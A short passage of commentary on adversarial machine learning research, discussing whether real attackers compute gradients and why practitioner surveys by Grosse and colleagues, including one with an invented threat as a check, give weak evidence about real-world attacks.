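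Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful than their paper's title suggests. In a talk about the paper, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Surveys do not solve this problem, because they record what practitioners believe. As a check, Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat in their 2022 survey, in which training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real threats, but some still reported high concern about it. In the 2023 survey, respondents rated how likely they were to notice an attack. Their answers were spread so evenly around the middle of the scale that Grosse and colleagues judged them too uninformative to use.
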